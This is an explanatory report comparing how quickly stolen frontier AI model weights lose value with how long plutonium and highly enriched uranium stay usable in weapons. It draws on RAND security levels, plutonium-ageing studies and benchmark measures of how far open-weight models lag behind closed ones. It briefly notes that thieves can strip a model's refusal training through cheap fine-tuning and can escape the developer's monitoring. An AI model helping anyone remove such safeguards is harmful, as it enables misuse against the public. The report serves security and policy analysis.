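# How fast stolen AI model weights lose their value, compared with plutonium

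## What does a thief gain from plutonium, and what from model weights?

Plutonium and highly enriched uranium are the materials that explode in a nuclear weapon. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model, such as those behind ChatGPT. States guard plutonium and AI companies guard the weights of their best models for much the same reason. Each is the product of a long and expensive process, which a thief can skip by stealing it. This resemblance has influenced the politics of AI. Klyman and Piliero (2024) recall in *AI and the A-bomb* that the UN Secretary-General proposed an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, and that the head of OpenAI suggested an AI counterpart to the US regulator of nuclear plants.

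Plutonium stays useful to a thief for much longer than model weights do. Plutonium stolen in 1975 would still be usable in a weapon today, while the best AI model of early 2023 is already less capable than models anyone can download for free.

### Fissile material

A nuclear explosion is a chain reaction. A neutron splits a heavy nucleus, which releases a few more neutrons, and some of those split other nuclei. If each split causes more than one other, the energy release grows, and in a bomb it grows extremely fast. A few kilograms of uranium-235 are worth guarding because the complete fission of one kilogram releases as much energy as 17,000 tons of TNT, according to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science.

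Fissile material can sustain a nuclear chain reaction, and for weapons the term means plutonium and highly enriched uranium (HEU). Physicists use "fissile" more narrowly, for isotopes (variants of an element that differ in mass) that even slow neutrons can split. Some plutonium isotopes don't meet this narrower definition but still work in a bomb.

Fissile material is the scarce ingredient because almost none of it occurs naturally in usable form. Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself. The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so an enrichment plant has to separate them by their 1.3 percent difference in mass, which takes sophisticated machinery in large, costly buildings. Uranium counts as highly enriched uranium (HEU) once uranium-235 makes up 20 percent of it.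 Weapons programmes usually enrich it to 90 percent or more, but any HEU could be used in a weapon, given enough material and expertise, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics*.

Plutonium barely exists in nature. Reactors produce it when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. Weapons makers normally obtain it by reprocessing, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes as separating the plutonium from the irradiated uranium. The National Academies called the lack of access to enrichment technology one of the primary technical barriers to the spread of nuclear weapons, and saw a similar barrier in reprocessing. A thief who steals separated plutonium avoids both barriers, but still needs a weapon design, the non-nuclear parts and the means to work the metal.

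The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out that somebody could make a nuclear explosive. This gives a rough idea of how much a thief would have to take. The threshold is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of contained uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium (HEU). That much uranium-235 is contained in about 28 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent, or 125 kilograms enriched to 20 percent.

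The IAEA uses its "significant quantity", 8 kilograms for plutonium, to set how often it inspects, and the figure allows for losses in processing. Many writers mistake it for the minimum needed for a bomb, as Moore (2025) points out in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*. The US Department of Energy, which makes different assumptions about the adversary, uses 4 kilograms. Moore thinks that if the IAEA adopted that figure, its inspectors would have to visit about twice as often, on a budget that is already too small. The 8-kilogram figure is therefore a working threshold shaped partly by politics, and a smaller theft would not be harmless.

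The agency also estimates that a prepared state could turn diverted plutonium or HEU metal into weapon components in seven to ten days, or in one to three months if the material is still inside irradiated fuel. A thief who has everything else ready can therefore use the metal almost at once, or store it for decades.

### Model weights

Developers train a model by running vast amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs become useful. A leading model's weights are stored in a file that can be terabytes in size, and anyone who has the file can run the model.

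The standard work on protecting that file is *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024). It describes the weights as combining all the costly inputs of AI development: computing power, training data and improvements in method. It cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, which leave out much of the spending on staff and infrastructure. Both were frontier models of 2023, meaning they were at or near the highest capability reached at the time.

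Running a finished model costs very little compared with training it. RAND put the cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. At that rate, the money spent training GPT-4 would have bought more than 15 trillion tokens of output, or over 11 trillion words. These prices are now out of date, but model weights are worth stealing because training a model costs so much more than running it.

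A thief still needs chips to run the model, some skill in machine learning, and knowledge of the model's architecture (the structure into which the numbers fit), which he may be able to infer from the weights. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who led RAND's study, called these "fairly small potatoes" compared with the work of producing the weights. That seems right for a state or a large company, but less obviously so for a lone criminal, who would have to find somewhere to run a model that large, at any useful scale, without being noticed.

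In return, the thief escapes the developer's control. A company that offers a model over the internet can watch for abuse and refuse service, but it can do neither once the model runs on someone else's machines. Companies also train models to refuse dangerous requests. The thief can undo that with fine-tuning, a short extra round of training that Klyman and Piliero describe as easy and inexpensive.

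When a thief steals eight kilograms of plutonium, the owner no longer has it, it can be in only one place at a time, and a bomb uses it up. A thief who steals model weights leaves the original in place and can make as many copies as he likes. Klyman and Piliero grant that nuclear weapons and AI both depend on scarce physical inputs, enrichment or reprocessing plants in one case and advanced chips in the other. But reactors and centrifuges are hard to move across a border unseen, while a leaked model cannot be recovered. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly, and cited press reports about a Meta model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

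Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and customers reach it only through a website or a programming interface. The US telecommunications agency NTIA treats openness as a spectrum, since a developer can publish the weights and still withhold the training data or the code. For theft, the relevant question is whether the weights are public, since nobody needs to steal a file that is free to download.

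Weights are also different from the know-how behind them. An algorithmic insight is a technique or other know-how that makes AI systems cheaper to build or more capable, and it is an algorithmic secret for as long as its owner keeps it confidential. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that stolen weights are ready to use, while a stolen insight helps a thief who has chips, data and engineers build better models, possibly for several generations. It adds that some of the most valuable insights are compact enough to leak in a casual conversation.

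### Five levels of protection

RAND's 2024 study sorts attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and defines a security level (SL) for each class.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | What one operation can draw on |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
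| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with far fewer resources but real access |
| SL4 | Routine operations of leading state hacking and intelligence agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state infrastructure |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, some years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion |

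The most capable states can mount more than a hundred SL4-type operations a year but only a handful of the SL5 type. RAND cautiously defines SL5, its top level, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most SL5-type operations, and judged in 2024 that nobody could yet build one. The experts it consulted disagreed widely about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

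They agreed more about the lower levels, which consist largely of ordinary good practice. The higher levels start to interfere with a company's work. SL5 would require a company to keep its weights on a completely isolated network except when serving customers, accept slower research, and probably seek help from national security agencies. Some of the preparations could take years. A company deciding whether to take these measures will want to know how long a model stays worth stealing.

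### Three ways to lose value

An asset can lose its value to a thief in three ways, and discussions of "outdated" AI models tend to run them together.

Physical decay changes a thing until it no longer does its job. Milk goes sour, for example, and would do so even if there were no other milk in the world.

A thing becomes obsolete when something better exists, even if the thing itself has not changed. A racing car that won last season can lap the track in the same time this season, but it loses because the other teams have built faster cars.

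Diffusion is the loss of value when everyone can get an equivalent. A restaurant's secret recipe, for example, is worth stealing until a newspaper prints it. After that, the dish tastes as good as before and there may be no better one, but a burglar who steals the recipe card gets only what every reader of the paper has.

Plutonium decays so slowly that it stays usable for decades. It also loses hardly any value to obsolescence. Weapons have improved enormously since 1945, but a crude bomb would still destroy a city centre as thoroughly as it did then. Klyman and Piliero make a related point when they list advantages that do not plateau as one of the traits that distinguish AI from nuclear weapons. On diffusion, the National Academies observed that the barriers around enrichment and reprocessing had eroded somewhat as knowledge and equipment spread. But published knowledge alone does not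 give anyone enriched uranium or 8 kilograms of plutonium.

Unlike plutonium, model weights do not decay. A disk may fail, but a copy of the file is perfect, and the model will perform in ten years exactly as it does today, given hardware to run it. Weights lose value through obsolescence, which begins when somebody releases a better model, as happens every few months at present, and then through diffusion, when an open-weight model catches up.

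Obsolescence and diffusion affect the value of stolen weights differently. If a company replaces its best closed model with a better one, the old model is obsolete, and a rival firm that steals it gets a second-rate product. A criminal who wanted it to help with an attack is no worse off, because he still has a capable model without safeguards and the public does not. Diffusion does affect him. If another developer publishes an open-weight model just as good as the stolen one, the theft no longer gives him anything he couldn't download. Nevo made much the same distinction when Rodriguez asked him whether newer models limit the value of stolen weights. He thought they mattered for competition between countries, though even there a theft might put the thief years ahead of where he would otherwise have been. He thought they were irrelevant to deliberate misuse. A model that can help someone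 do something terrible can still do so after its developer has moved on to a stronger one.

RAND accepts that once a developer has made a model public, which is the purest form of diffusion, there is no value in securing particular copies of it. The case is harder to judge when someone else's open-weight model has matched a closed one. Securing the closed model then loses its value only if the two are equivalent in the abilities that made the closed one dangerous, and equal scores on general tests do not guarantee that.

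Algorithmic insights can go stale too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues speak of an insight's shelf life, the time for which it gives its holder an edge. They note that it can end when a better technique comes along or somebody else makes the same discovery. Discovery by a single rival is often a step towards diffusion.

If the danger of losing a model passes when a free equivalent appears, its protection window (the period in which a theft would do enough harm to justify strong security) could be a matter of months, shorter than the time it takes to build the most demanding defences. But a leading developer always has a newest model that is still within its protection window.

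How quickly weights lose value may also affect what thieves want. A patient thief might decide that a model which will soon have a free equivalent is not worth the risk and expense of stealing. A thief in a hurry might steal it early, or return for each new model. A thief who can train his own models might ignore the weights and steal the insights that produced them.

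## How long do plutonium and highly enriched uranium stay usable in weapons?

Plutonium and highly enriched uranium (HEU) both stay usable for longer than any thief is likely to plan ahead. HEU barely changes with age. Plutonium does change, and US scientists have argued for two decades about whether a precisely engineered plutonium part in a finished warhead will still perform as designed after 80 or 100 years. That is a much stricter test than whether the metal can still explode.

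### The arithmetic of decay

Plutonium and uranium atoms are unstable. Over time they decay, which means they emit a particle and turn into atoms of another element. Nobody can predict when a particular atom will decay, but half of any large batch of an isotope will have decayed after a fixed period, the half-life. If an isotope has a half-life T, the fraction left after a time t is (1/2)^(t/T).

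Plutonium-239 makes up at least 93 percent of the plutonium in US weapons. It has a half-life of about 24,100 years, so about 0.14 percent of it decays in 50 years. In that time, 11 or 12 grams of an 8-kilogram stock of plutonium-239 would decay into uranium-235, which is also fissile.

Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years. Out of 25 kilograms, little more than a milligram would decay in 50 years.

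The table also applies the same formula to two short-lived isotopes. Plutonium-241 is an impurity in weapons plutonium, and tritium is a form of hydrogen that modern warheads use to raise their yield.

| Isotope | Half-life | Share gone after 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium-235 | about 700 million years | 0.000005% |
| Plutonium-239 | about 24,100 years | 0.14% |
| Plutonium-241 | about 14 years | 91% |
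| Tritium | about 12 years | 94% |

*Pit Lifetime* (Hemley, Meiron and colleagues, 2007) reports that plutonium-241 makes up only about 0.5 percent of the plutonium in a warhead but causes most of the early change in composition. In 8 kilograms of weapons plutonium, about 36 grams of plutonium-241 would decay in 50 years, three times the loss of plutonium-239. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241, which fissions less readily. Americium also emits gamma rays, which pass through gloves that would stop plutonium's alpha particles, so old plutonium is more hazardous to work with than new. The build-up levels off after a few decades, when little plutonium-241 remains. Because americium is a different element, a chemical plant can remove it.

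Hemley and colleagues calculated that if a warhead's plutonium aged only through changes in its composition, it would last from several hundred to more than a thousand years, depending on the weapon.

### Damage to the metal

Researchers found it harder to determine how decades of decay affect the metal's structure. When a plutonium-239 nucleus decays, it emits an alpha particle (two protons and two neutrons bound together), and the remaining uranium atom recoils. According to *Plutonium Pit Production* (Spaulding 2025), a report for the Union of Concerned Scientists, each decay displaces about 2,500 atoms. At that rate, every atom in the metal is displaced about once every ten years.

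About nine in ten of the displaced atoms return to a normal position in the crystal almost immediately, and the rest leave defects. Each alpha particle picks up two electrons and becomes a helium atom, and the helium collects in tiny bubbles.

Engineers most feared void swelling. Some metals inside nuclear reactors seem sound for years under radiation and then begin to swell, as gaps in the crystal merge into larger holes. Early estimates suggested that plutonium could start swelling 10 to 100 years after manufacture, by as much as 1 percent in volume per decade, which would ruin a warhead's core.

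### Tests on old and artificially aged plutonium

That core, a shell of plutonium with some other metals, is called a pit. The United States made almost all its present pits in the late 1970s and the 1980s, and closed the factory that made them in 1989. It then gave up full-scale nuclear tests, so it cannot explode an old warhead to see whether it works. In 1997 the weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore began studying how pits age.

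According to *Plutonium at 150 years* (Heller, 2012), Livermore's own account of the work, the researchers took samples from pits that were 15 to 44 years old. To study the effects of longer aging, they made fresh alloy containing 7.5 percent plutonium-238, which has a half-life of only 87 years. This alloy accumulates radiation damage 16 times as fast as ordinary weapons plutonium. They kept it warmer than the pit samples so that the metal's self-repair would speed up too. They measured the length of the samples to within a ten-thousandth of a millimetre, weighed them in liquid to find their density, and pulled them apart to test their strength.

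By 2006 the artificial samples had reached an equivalent age of 65 years, and neither set showed any significant change in density or strength. The laboratories concluded that most pits would last at least 85 years. JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government, reviewed their work and estimated that most types would last more than 100 years. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the warheads, published both estimates in *Studies Show Plutonium Degradation in U.S. Nuclear Weapons Will Not Affect Reliability* (2006).

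The JASON review by Hemley and colleagues drew on the metal samples, computer simulations and the records of past underground explosions, some of which had used pits of different ages. The reviewers found no sign in those records of any ageing process that would harm performance within a century. They also gave a reason to think void swelling would never happen. The form of plutonium used in pits already has an unusually open crystal structure, so a disturbance tends to make it denser, while voids would require it to become less dense.

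JASON bases a pit's "lifetime" on the weapon's margin, M, which is how far the expected output of its first stage exceeds the minimum needed to set off the second. The government certifies each type of weapon each year only if M is larger than U, the uncertainty in these estimates, so the pit's lifetime ends when the two become equal. In the simplest case, ageing reduces the margin by a known amount, S, every year and the uncertainty stays the same. The lifetime is then (M − U)/S, where M and U are the starting values.

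Suppose, with invented numbers, that ageing reduces a weapon's margin by one unit a year and that the margin must stay above an uncertainty of 100 units. A weapon that starts with a margin of 300 units would last 200 years, and one that starts with 150 would last 50, even though the plutonium in both ages identically. A short pit lifetime can therefore reflect a small design margin more than poor plutonium.

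JASON wanted samples with damage equivalent to a century or more of ageing, so that nobody would have to extrapolate. By 2012, Livermore had artificially aged samples with an equivalent age of 150 years and naturally aged ones that were 50 years old. Heller reports that the metal had become stronger and more brittle, that the helium bubbles stopped growing at one or two nanometres across, and that the volume should increase by only 0.25 percent in a century. Spaulding adds that the oldest samples passed an equivalent of 200 years in 2015 and still showed no void swelling.

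These results are reassuring but have two weaknesses. First, a sample aged quickly may not match one that aged slowly, because some kinds of radiation damage may depend on how fast the radiation arrives, and different kinds of self-repair need different temperatures. Second, the strength tests pulled on the metal gently at ordinary pressures, and Hemley and colleagues had already warned that the relevance of such tests to a nuclear explosion was unclear.

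### A more cautious letter, and a disputed summary

JASON returned to the subject in November 2019 with a short letter, which NNSA (2020) passed on to Congress. JASON saw no impending problem, but warned that the computer models might not be valid for very old pits and complained that the laboratories had given ageing research too little priority since 2006. It urged the government to start making pits again "as expeditiously as possible", because even in the best case some pits in service would be 80 years old before replacements arrived.

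The letter's findings are in a classified appendix, so its critics had little to examine. In the Federation of American Scientists' *NNSA Moves to Expand Plutonium Pit Production*, Stephen Young of the Union of Concerned Scientists objected that the letter contained no data. Steve Fetter of the University of Maryland noted that the letter called for research into how long unacceptable degradation would take, which he thought implied that existing work had not settled the question.

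Congress then ordered a fuller study, which JASON finished in March 2026. NNSA has not published it. In July the agency released a two-page unclassified summary with the whole text blacked out. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores* questioned whether this was suppression. On 7 August NNSA released the summary again with only a contact's name removed.

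The public summary of JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026) expresses less concern than the 2019 letter and is less specific than the 2006 review. Tests before 2010 had shown no degradation that mattered to weapons. After 2010, researchers began to see some effects in both naturally and artificially aged samples, though the summary does not describe them. JASON concludes that the plutonium "appears to be aging slowly" and that the changes "do not call into question present weapons performance". The summary gives no lifetime in years, but JASON expects updated assessments for each weapon by fiscal year 2030.

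A lot of money depends on how people read those two pages. *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'* (Liang, 2026) reports that NNSA provisionally estimates the cost of one of its two planned pit factories at $25 billion. SRS Watch, which campaigns against that factory, fairly points out in *FOIA Document from NNSA* (2026) that JASON no longer asks for speed and now speaks only of production capabilities "that may be needed". SRS Watch also says that pits can still last 100 years or more, which the summary neither confirms nor withdraws. Spaulding, in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* (2026), says the study found that ageing poses no risk to the integrity of the existing stockpile. This also goes a little too far, because JASON vouched for the pits' present performance and left their future performance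 to further experiments.

### An old part and old metal

Even if the pessimists are right, the plutonium will still be usable in weapons. Their remedy is to make new pits, and the United States would make them from old plutonium because its production reactors shut down in the late 1980s. A factory would purify and recast the existing metal. This removes the accumulated helium and americium and gives the metal a new crystal structure, so the pit starts aging from zero even though its plutonium-239 may date from the 1950s.

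Plutonium older than that still exists. Scientists at a US government laboratory, PNNL (2009), analysed a sample from a waste burial site and traced it to the first batch separated at Hanford, in Washington state, on 9 December 1944. By the time they published, less than 0.2 percent of its plutonium-239 had decayed.

A thief would find it harder than a government to keep old plutonium usable. Plutonium corrodes in air, its shavings can catch fire, and the dust is dangerous to breathe. Spaulding describes thousands of retired American pits that unsuitable containers may have damaged, so a poorly stored stolen stock could also deteriorate. Corrosion changes the plutonium's chemical form without destroying any of it, but recovering the metal takes a specialised plant. After decades of poor storage, a state that acquired stolen plutonium could probably restore it, but a criminal group probably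 couldn't.

A thief, however, does not need to meet NNSA's standard. An American warhead has to deliver a predictable yield every time, in a compact design with little room for error. Someone who wants to threaten a city can accept much more uncertainty about the result.

### Better bombs do not weaken old ones

The Nagasaki bomb contained six kilograms of plutonium. About one kilogram of it fissioned, releasing as much energy as 20,000 tons of TNT, according to the physicists Richard Garwin and Frank von Hippel in their foreword to Spaulding's report. Today's warheads are tens of times as powerful and weigh less than a tenth as much, so the 1945 design is far out of date.

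Even so, a bomb does the same damage whether or not someone else has a larger one. The Center for Public Integrity (2015), an American investigative newsroom, cites a US government estimate that a bomb with about half the yield of the one dropped on Nagasaki would kill hundreds of thousands of people and leave a wasteland a mile across.

Obsolescence matters more to a state that wants a modern arsenal. The Nagasaki bomb, which was five feet across and weighed almost a thousand times as much as the plutonium in it, would be far too bulky for a modern missile. But only the design is obsolete, and the state can put the same plutonium into a better one. Stolen material from the 1970s would work as well as material made last year.

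Plutonium and highly enriched uranium have hardly begun to spread. The Center for Public Integrity reported that about two dozen countries have enough material for a bomb. They keep it under guard, so their having it doesn't help anyone else get some. A state that wants nuclear weapons for political pressure loses some of its advantage when a rival acquires them, as the United States did after the first Soviet test in 1949. But its own bombs remain just as destructive, and it usually wants more of them.

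### Uranium that turned up years later

Smugglers have acted as if stolen nuclear material would stay usable. In 1994, a butcher in St Petersburg kept about three kilograms of stolen weapons-grade uranium in a jar in his refrigerator while he and two friends looked for a buyer.

US and French analysts concluded that HEU seized in Bulgaria in 1999, in Paris in 2001 and in Chișinău, the capital of Moldova, in 2011 all came from the same Russian stock, according to the Center for Public Integrity. Each seizure involved only a few grams, in near-identical packaging, which the sellers had offered as a sample from a larger stock. Uranium decays far too slowly to become unusable in a weapon, but its decay leaves traces that a good laboratory can measure. Scientists at Livermore used these traces to date the Bulgarian uranium to within a month of 30 October 1993.

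If so, the Moldovan sample was probably about 18 years old and had lost less than two parts in a hundred million of its uranium-235. The sellers hoped to get roughly $36 million for a kilogram. This was only an asking price, and their customer was working with the police, so it is poor evidence of what a real buyer would have paid, but it does suggest that the sellers saw no reason to discount the uranium for its age. The IAEA confirms that the Moldovan police seized several grams and that three people were convicted.

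The existence of the larger stock is much less certain. The sellers in Paris spoke of 30 kilograms and those in Chișinău of 10, but nobody has found either. The analysis linking the 2011 sample to the earlier two is confidential, and the newsroom relied largely on anonymous officials. One said that a weapons-grade cache had been "in the wild since the mid-1990s". Russia has not acknowledged any such loss.

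Cases like these are rare. States reported 4,626 incidents involving nuclear or other radioactive material to the IAEA between 1993 and 2025, and Nuclear Engineering International reports that only 359 had a confirmed or likely connection with trafficking or malicious use. Most of those involved small quantities. But if a bomb's worth of HEU went missing in 1993, it is as dangerous today as it was then, and it will remain so for longer than a human lifetime.

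### Tritium, which does expire

Between 5 and 6 percent of tritium decays each year. Modern warheads use it to boost the first-stage explosion. According to Garwin and von Hippel, this raises the yield from the equivalent of a few hundred tons of TNT to about ten thousand tons. States with these warheads therefore have to keep making tritium in reactors and refilling their weapons. A thief who stole a modern warhead could not replace the tritium, and only about 6 percent of it would be left after 50 years.

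Other parts of a warhead wear out too. In its 2006 announcement, NNSA mentioned the chemical explosives and other organic components, and said that factors other than plutonium determine how long a complete weapon lasts. So a stolen warhead would slowly stop working while its plutonium stayed usable. A plutonium bomb can work without tritium, as the one dropped on Nagasaki did.

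## How soon is a frontier model matched, and what sets the pace?

Plutonium decays at a fixed rate, but how fast stolen model weights lose value depends on what other developers build and whether they give it away. By most measurements made in 2026, the best open-weight models were level with the best closed models of three to seven months earlier. A particular frontier model usually stays unmatched for longer. Two leading models of 2025 went unmatched for eight or nine months.

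### Putting all models on one scale

Testers compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. They can no longer use a benchmark to tell which model is ahead once every good model does well on it. For example, in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gave five leading models the same three sets of high-school competition math problems, and all five scored 95 percent or more on each set.

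The research group Epoch AI avoids this problem with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. It assumes that each AI model has a capability C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, which measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The expected score is σ(α(C − D)), where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty is expected to score 0.5. Because one value of C must account for all of a model's results, the index can compare two models that never took the same test, provided other models' results link the tests they did take.

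The units are arbitrary. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 points, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. OpenAI's GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 126, and its GPT-5.5 Pro, from April 2026, scores 159. The margins of error are wide (GPT-5's runs from 146 to 158), and scores shift as new results arrive. OpenAI's o3, for example, had 144 points in October 2025 and 147 the following May.

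### How far open-weight models trail

In May 2026 Epoch AI used the index to calculate how far open-weight models trailed closed ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The time between the two dates is the lag for that day.

The researchers judged whether a model was "significantly better" by randomly resampling their benchmark results many times and recalculating the index each time. They counted the open-weight model as having plausibly caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5 percent of the resamples.

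The average lag was four months. However, the 5 percent rule favors open-weight models, and the average rises to six months if they have to score higher outright. Six months is the safer figure for judging a theft, since a free model that might not be as good doesn't yet replace the stolen one. The average gap was 8 points, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 7 to 11, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

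Epoch AI's earlier calculation, from October 2025, gave a gap of three months and 7 points. It averaged over almost three years, starting in January 2023, while the later one covered five months, so the one-month difference is weak evidence that the gap has grown.

Others use the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) looks at the 23 open-weight models, out of 324 released by mid-June 2026, that scored higher than every earlier open-weight model. It measures each one's lag as the time since the release of the first closed model that scored at least as high. The lag peaked at 9.8 months in December 2024, with the Chinese model DeepSeek V3, and later fell to between 2 and 3.5 months.

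The most recent estimate is from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). On 3 December 2026, it put Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

Some estimates of the lag are longer. *What comes next with open models*, from the AI research newsletter Interconnects, puts open models 6 to 18 months behind the best closed ones and says this has always been the case.

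### Why the estimates differ

Much of the spread comes from the choice of test. In the summer of 2026, several testers examined the same open-weight model, GLM-5.2, and matched it with closed models of quite different ages. The Chinese company Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. The testers included CAISI and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July. AISI looked at cyber skills, meaning the ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems.

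| Test | Closed model at the same level | Released | Lag of GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, in *How far behind is open-source AI?* | GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Short cyber tasks, AISI | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4 months |
| Cyber benchmarks, CAISI | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4 months |
| All subjects together, CAISI | GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 months |
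| Long attacks on simulated networks, AISI | Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | just under 7 months |

How soon a model is matched depends on the length of the task. AISI's short tasks each test one skill, while its longer exercises test whether a model can carry out a whole operation by itself. In one exercise, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled. AISI regards this as weaker evidence, because it has only a few such exercises and cannot tell whether the model lacked cyber skill or lost track of a long task. In either case, someone who stole a model for long tasks would keep the advantage longer than someone who stole it for short ones.

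The lag in cyber capabilities has also varied over time. AISI measured 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, then 4 to 7 months for those released in spring 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its studies, gives 6 to 7 months for October 2026, when the best open-weight model was Z.ai's GLM-5.3. The same list includes a test unrelated to hacking, in which models look at photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, and open-weight models trailed by about seven months on that too.

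Secret tests give longer lags than public ones. On SWE-bench Verified, a public collection of real software problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 81. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Z.ai had placed its model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 for coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

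Epoch AI suggests that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to public benchmarks. Across a wider set of tests, open-weight models in mid-2026 were roughly 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. The private figures are probably closer to what a user would notice, but they may overstate the gap. Testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host can make a model look worse than it is.

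Outsiders cannot test unreleased models. Epoch AI notes that closed developers do not always release their most capable models, so its estimate may understate the true gap. An intruder in a developer's network might well steal one of these models, which would be further ahead than any published figure suggests.

### How long one model stays unmatched

All these figures measure the lag, which is the age of the closed model that today's best open-weight model equals. A stolen copy's value falls when anyone can download an equal model, so the relevant figure for a theft is the catch-up time, which is how long that takes after the closed model's release.

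The two can differ a great deal, as GPT-5 shows. OpenAI released it on 7 August 2025, with an ECI score of 150.0. Two Chinese models came close, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 with 148.2 in January 2026 and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 with 149.9 on 7 April. The first open-weight model to score higher appears to have been Kimi K2.6, with 151.6, on 20 April. GPT-5's catch-up time was therefore 256 days, more than eight months.

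Kimi K2.6 itself had a much shorter lag. It came out 153 days, or five months, after closed models passed its level with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was released on 18 November 2025 and scored 153.5 points. One day before K2.6 came out, the best open-weight model still fell just short of GPT-5, and the lag was 255 days. A single release therefore cut the lag by more than three months, but anyone who stole GPT-5 in August would still have had it for more than eight months before an open-weight model matched it.

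This happens because an open-weight model rarely gets exactly the same score as the closed model it overtakes. It usually scores higher, so the lag is measured from the next closed model up, which is newer. For a closed model that led the field at release, the catch-up time can never be shorter than the lag on the day it is matched. A company that took "four months behind" to mean it could relax after four months would usually relax too early.

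The following catch-up times for five OpenAI models are based on scores Epoch AI published in May 2026. Each model was at or near the top of the index when it appeared.

| Closed model | Released | First open-weight model with a higher score | Released | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 16 months |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | January 2025 | 4 months |
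| o1 | December 2024 | Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | July 2025 | 7 months |
| o3 | April 2025 | Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | January 2026 | 9 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | April 2026 | 8 months |

These dates are less exact than they look. The margins of error of GPT-5 and Kimi K2.6 overlap almost completely, and under the 5 percent rule GPT-5 might count as matched by January 2026 or earlier. Using different tests can also move the date by months. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate set of benchmarks for each period of AI development. On its reasoning tests, the first version of DeepSeek-R1 fell clearly short of o1-preview, OpenAI's early reasoning model, and only an update in May 2025 closed the gap, 8.5 months after o1-preview's release. On the ECI, the first R1 had already overtaken o1-preview after four months.

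For the most recent period, Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six. They conclude that the catch-up time halves from one period to the next and call the trend "remarkably consistent". Three periods are weak evidence for such a trend, especially since each has its own tests and its own choice of rivals. A fall from 8.5 months to six is also much less than a halving. Opus 4.5 was naturally passed sooner because it had scored lower than GPT-5.2 on the same tests.

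Nobody can know the catch-up time of today's best model until another model matches it, which may be why most published figures give the lag instead. At the end of May 2026, 191 days after Gemini 3 Pro's release, no open-weight model with an ECI score had matched it. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, seems to have been matched much sooner. OpenAI released it in September 2026. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra 53 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro 55. Kimi K3.1 Pro went on sale on 23 October, and Moonshot AI promised to release its weights by 4 November. Counting to that date, the catch-up time on the Artificial Analysis index was at most a little over two months.

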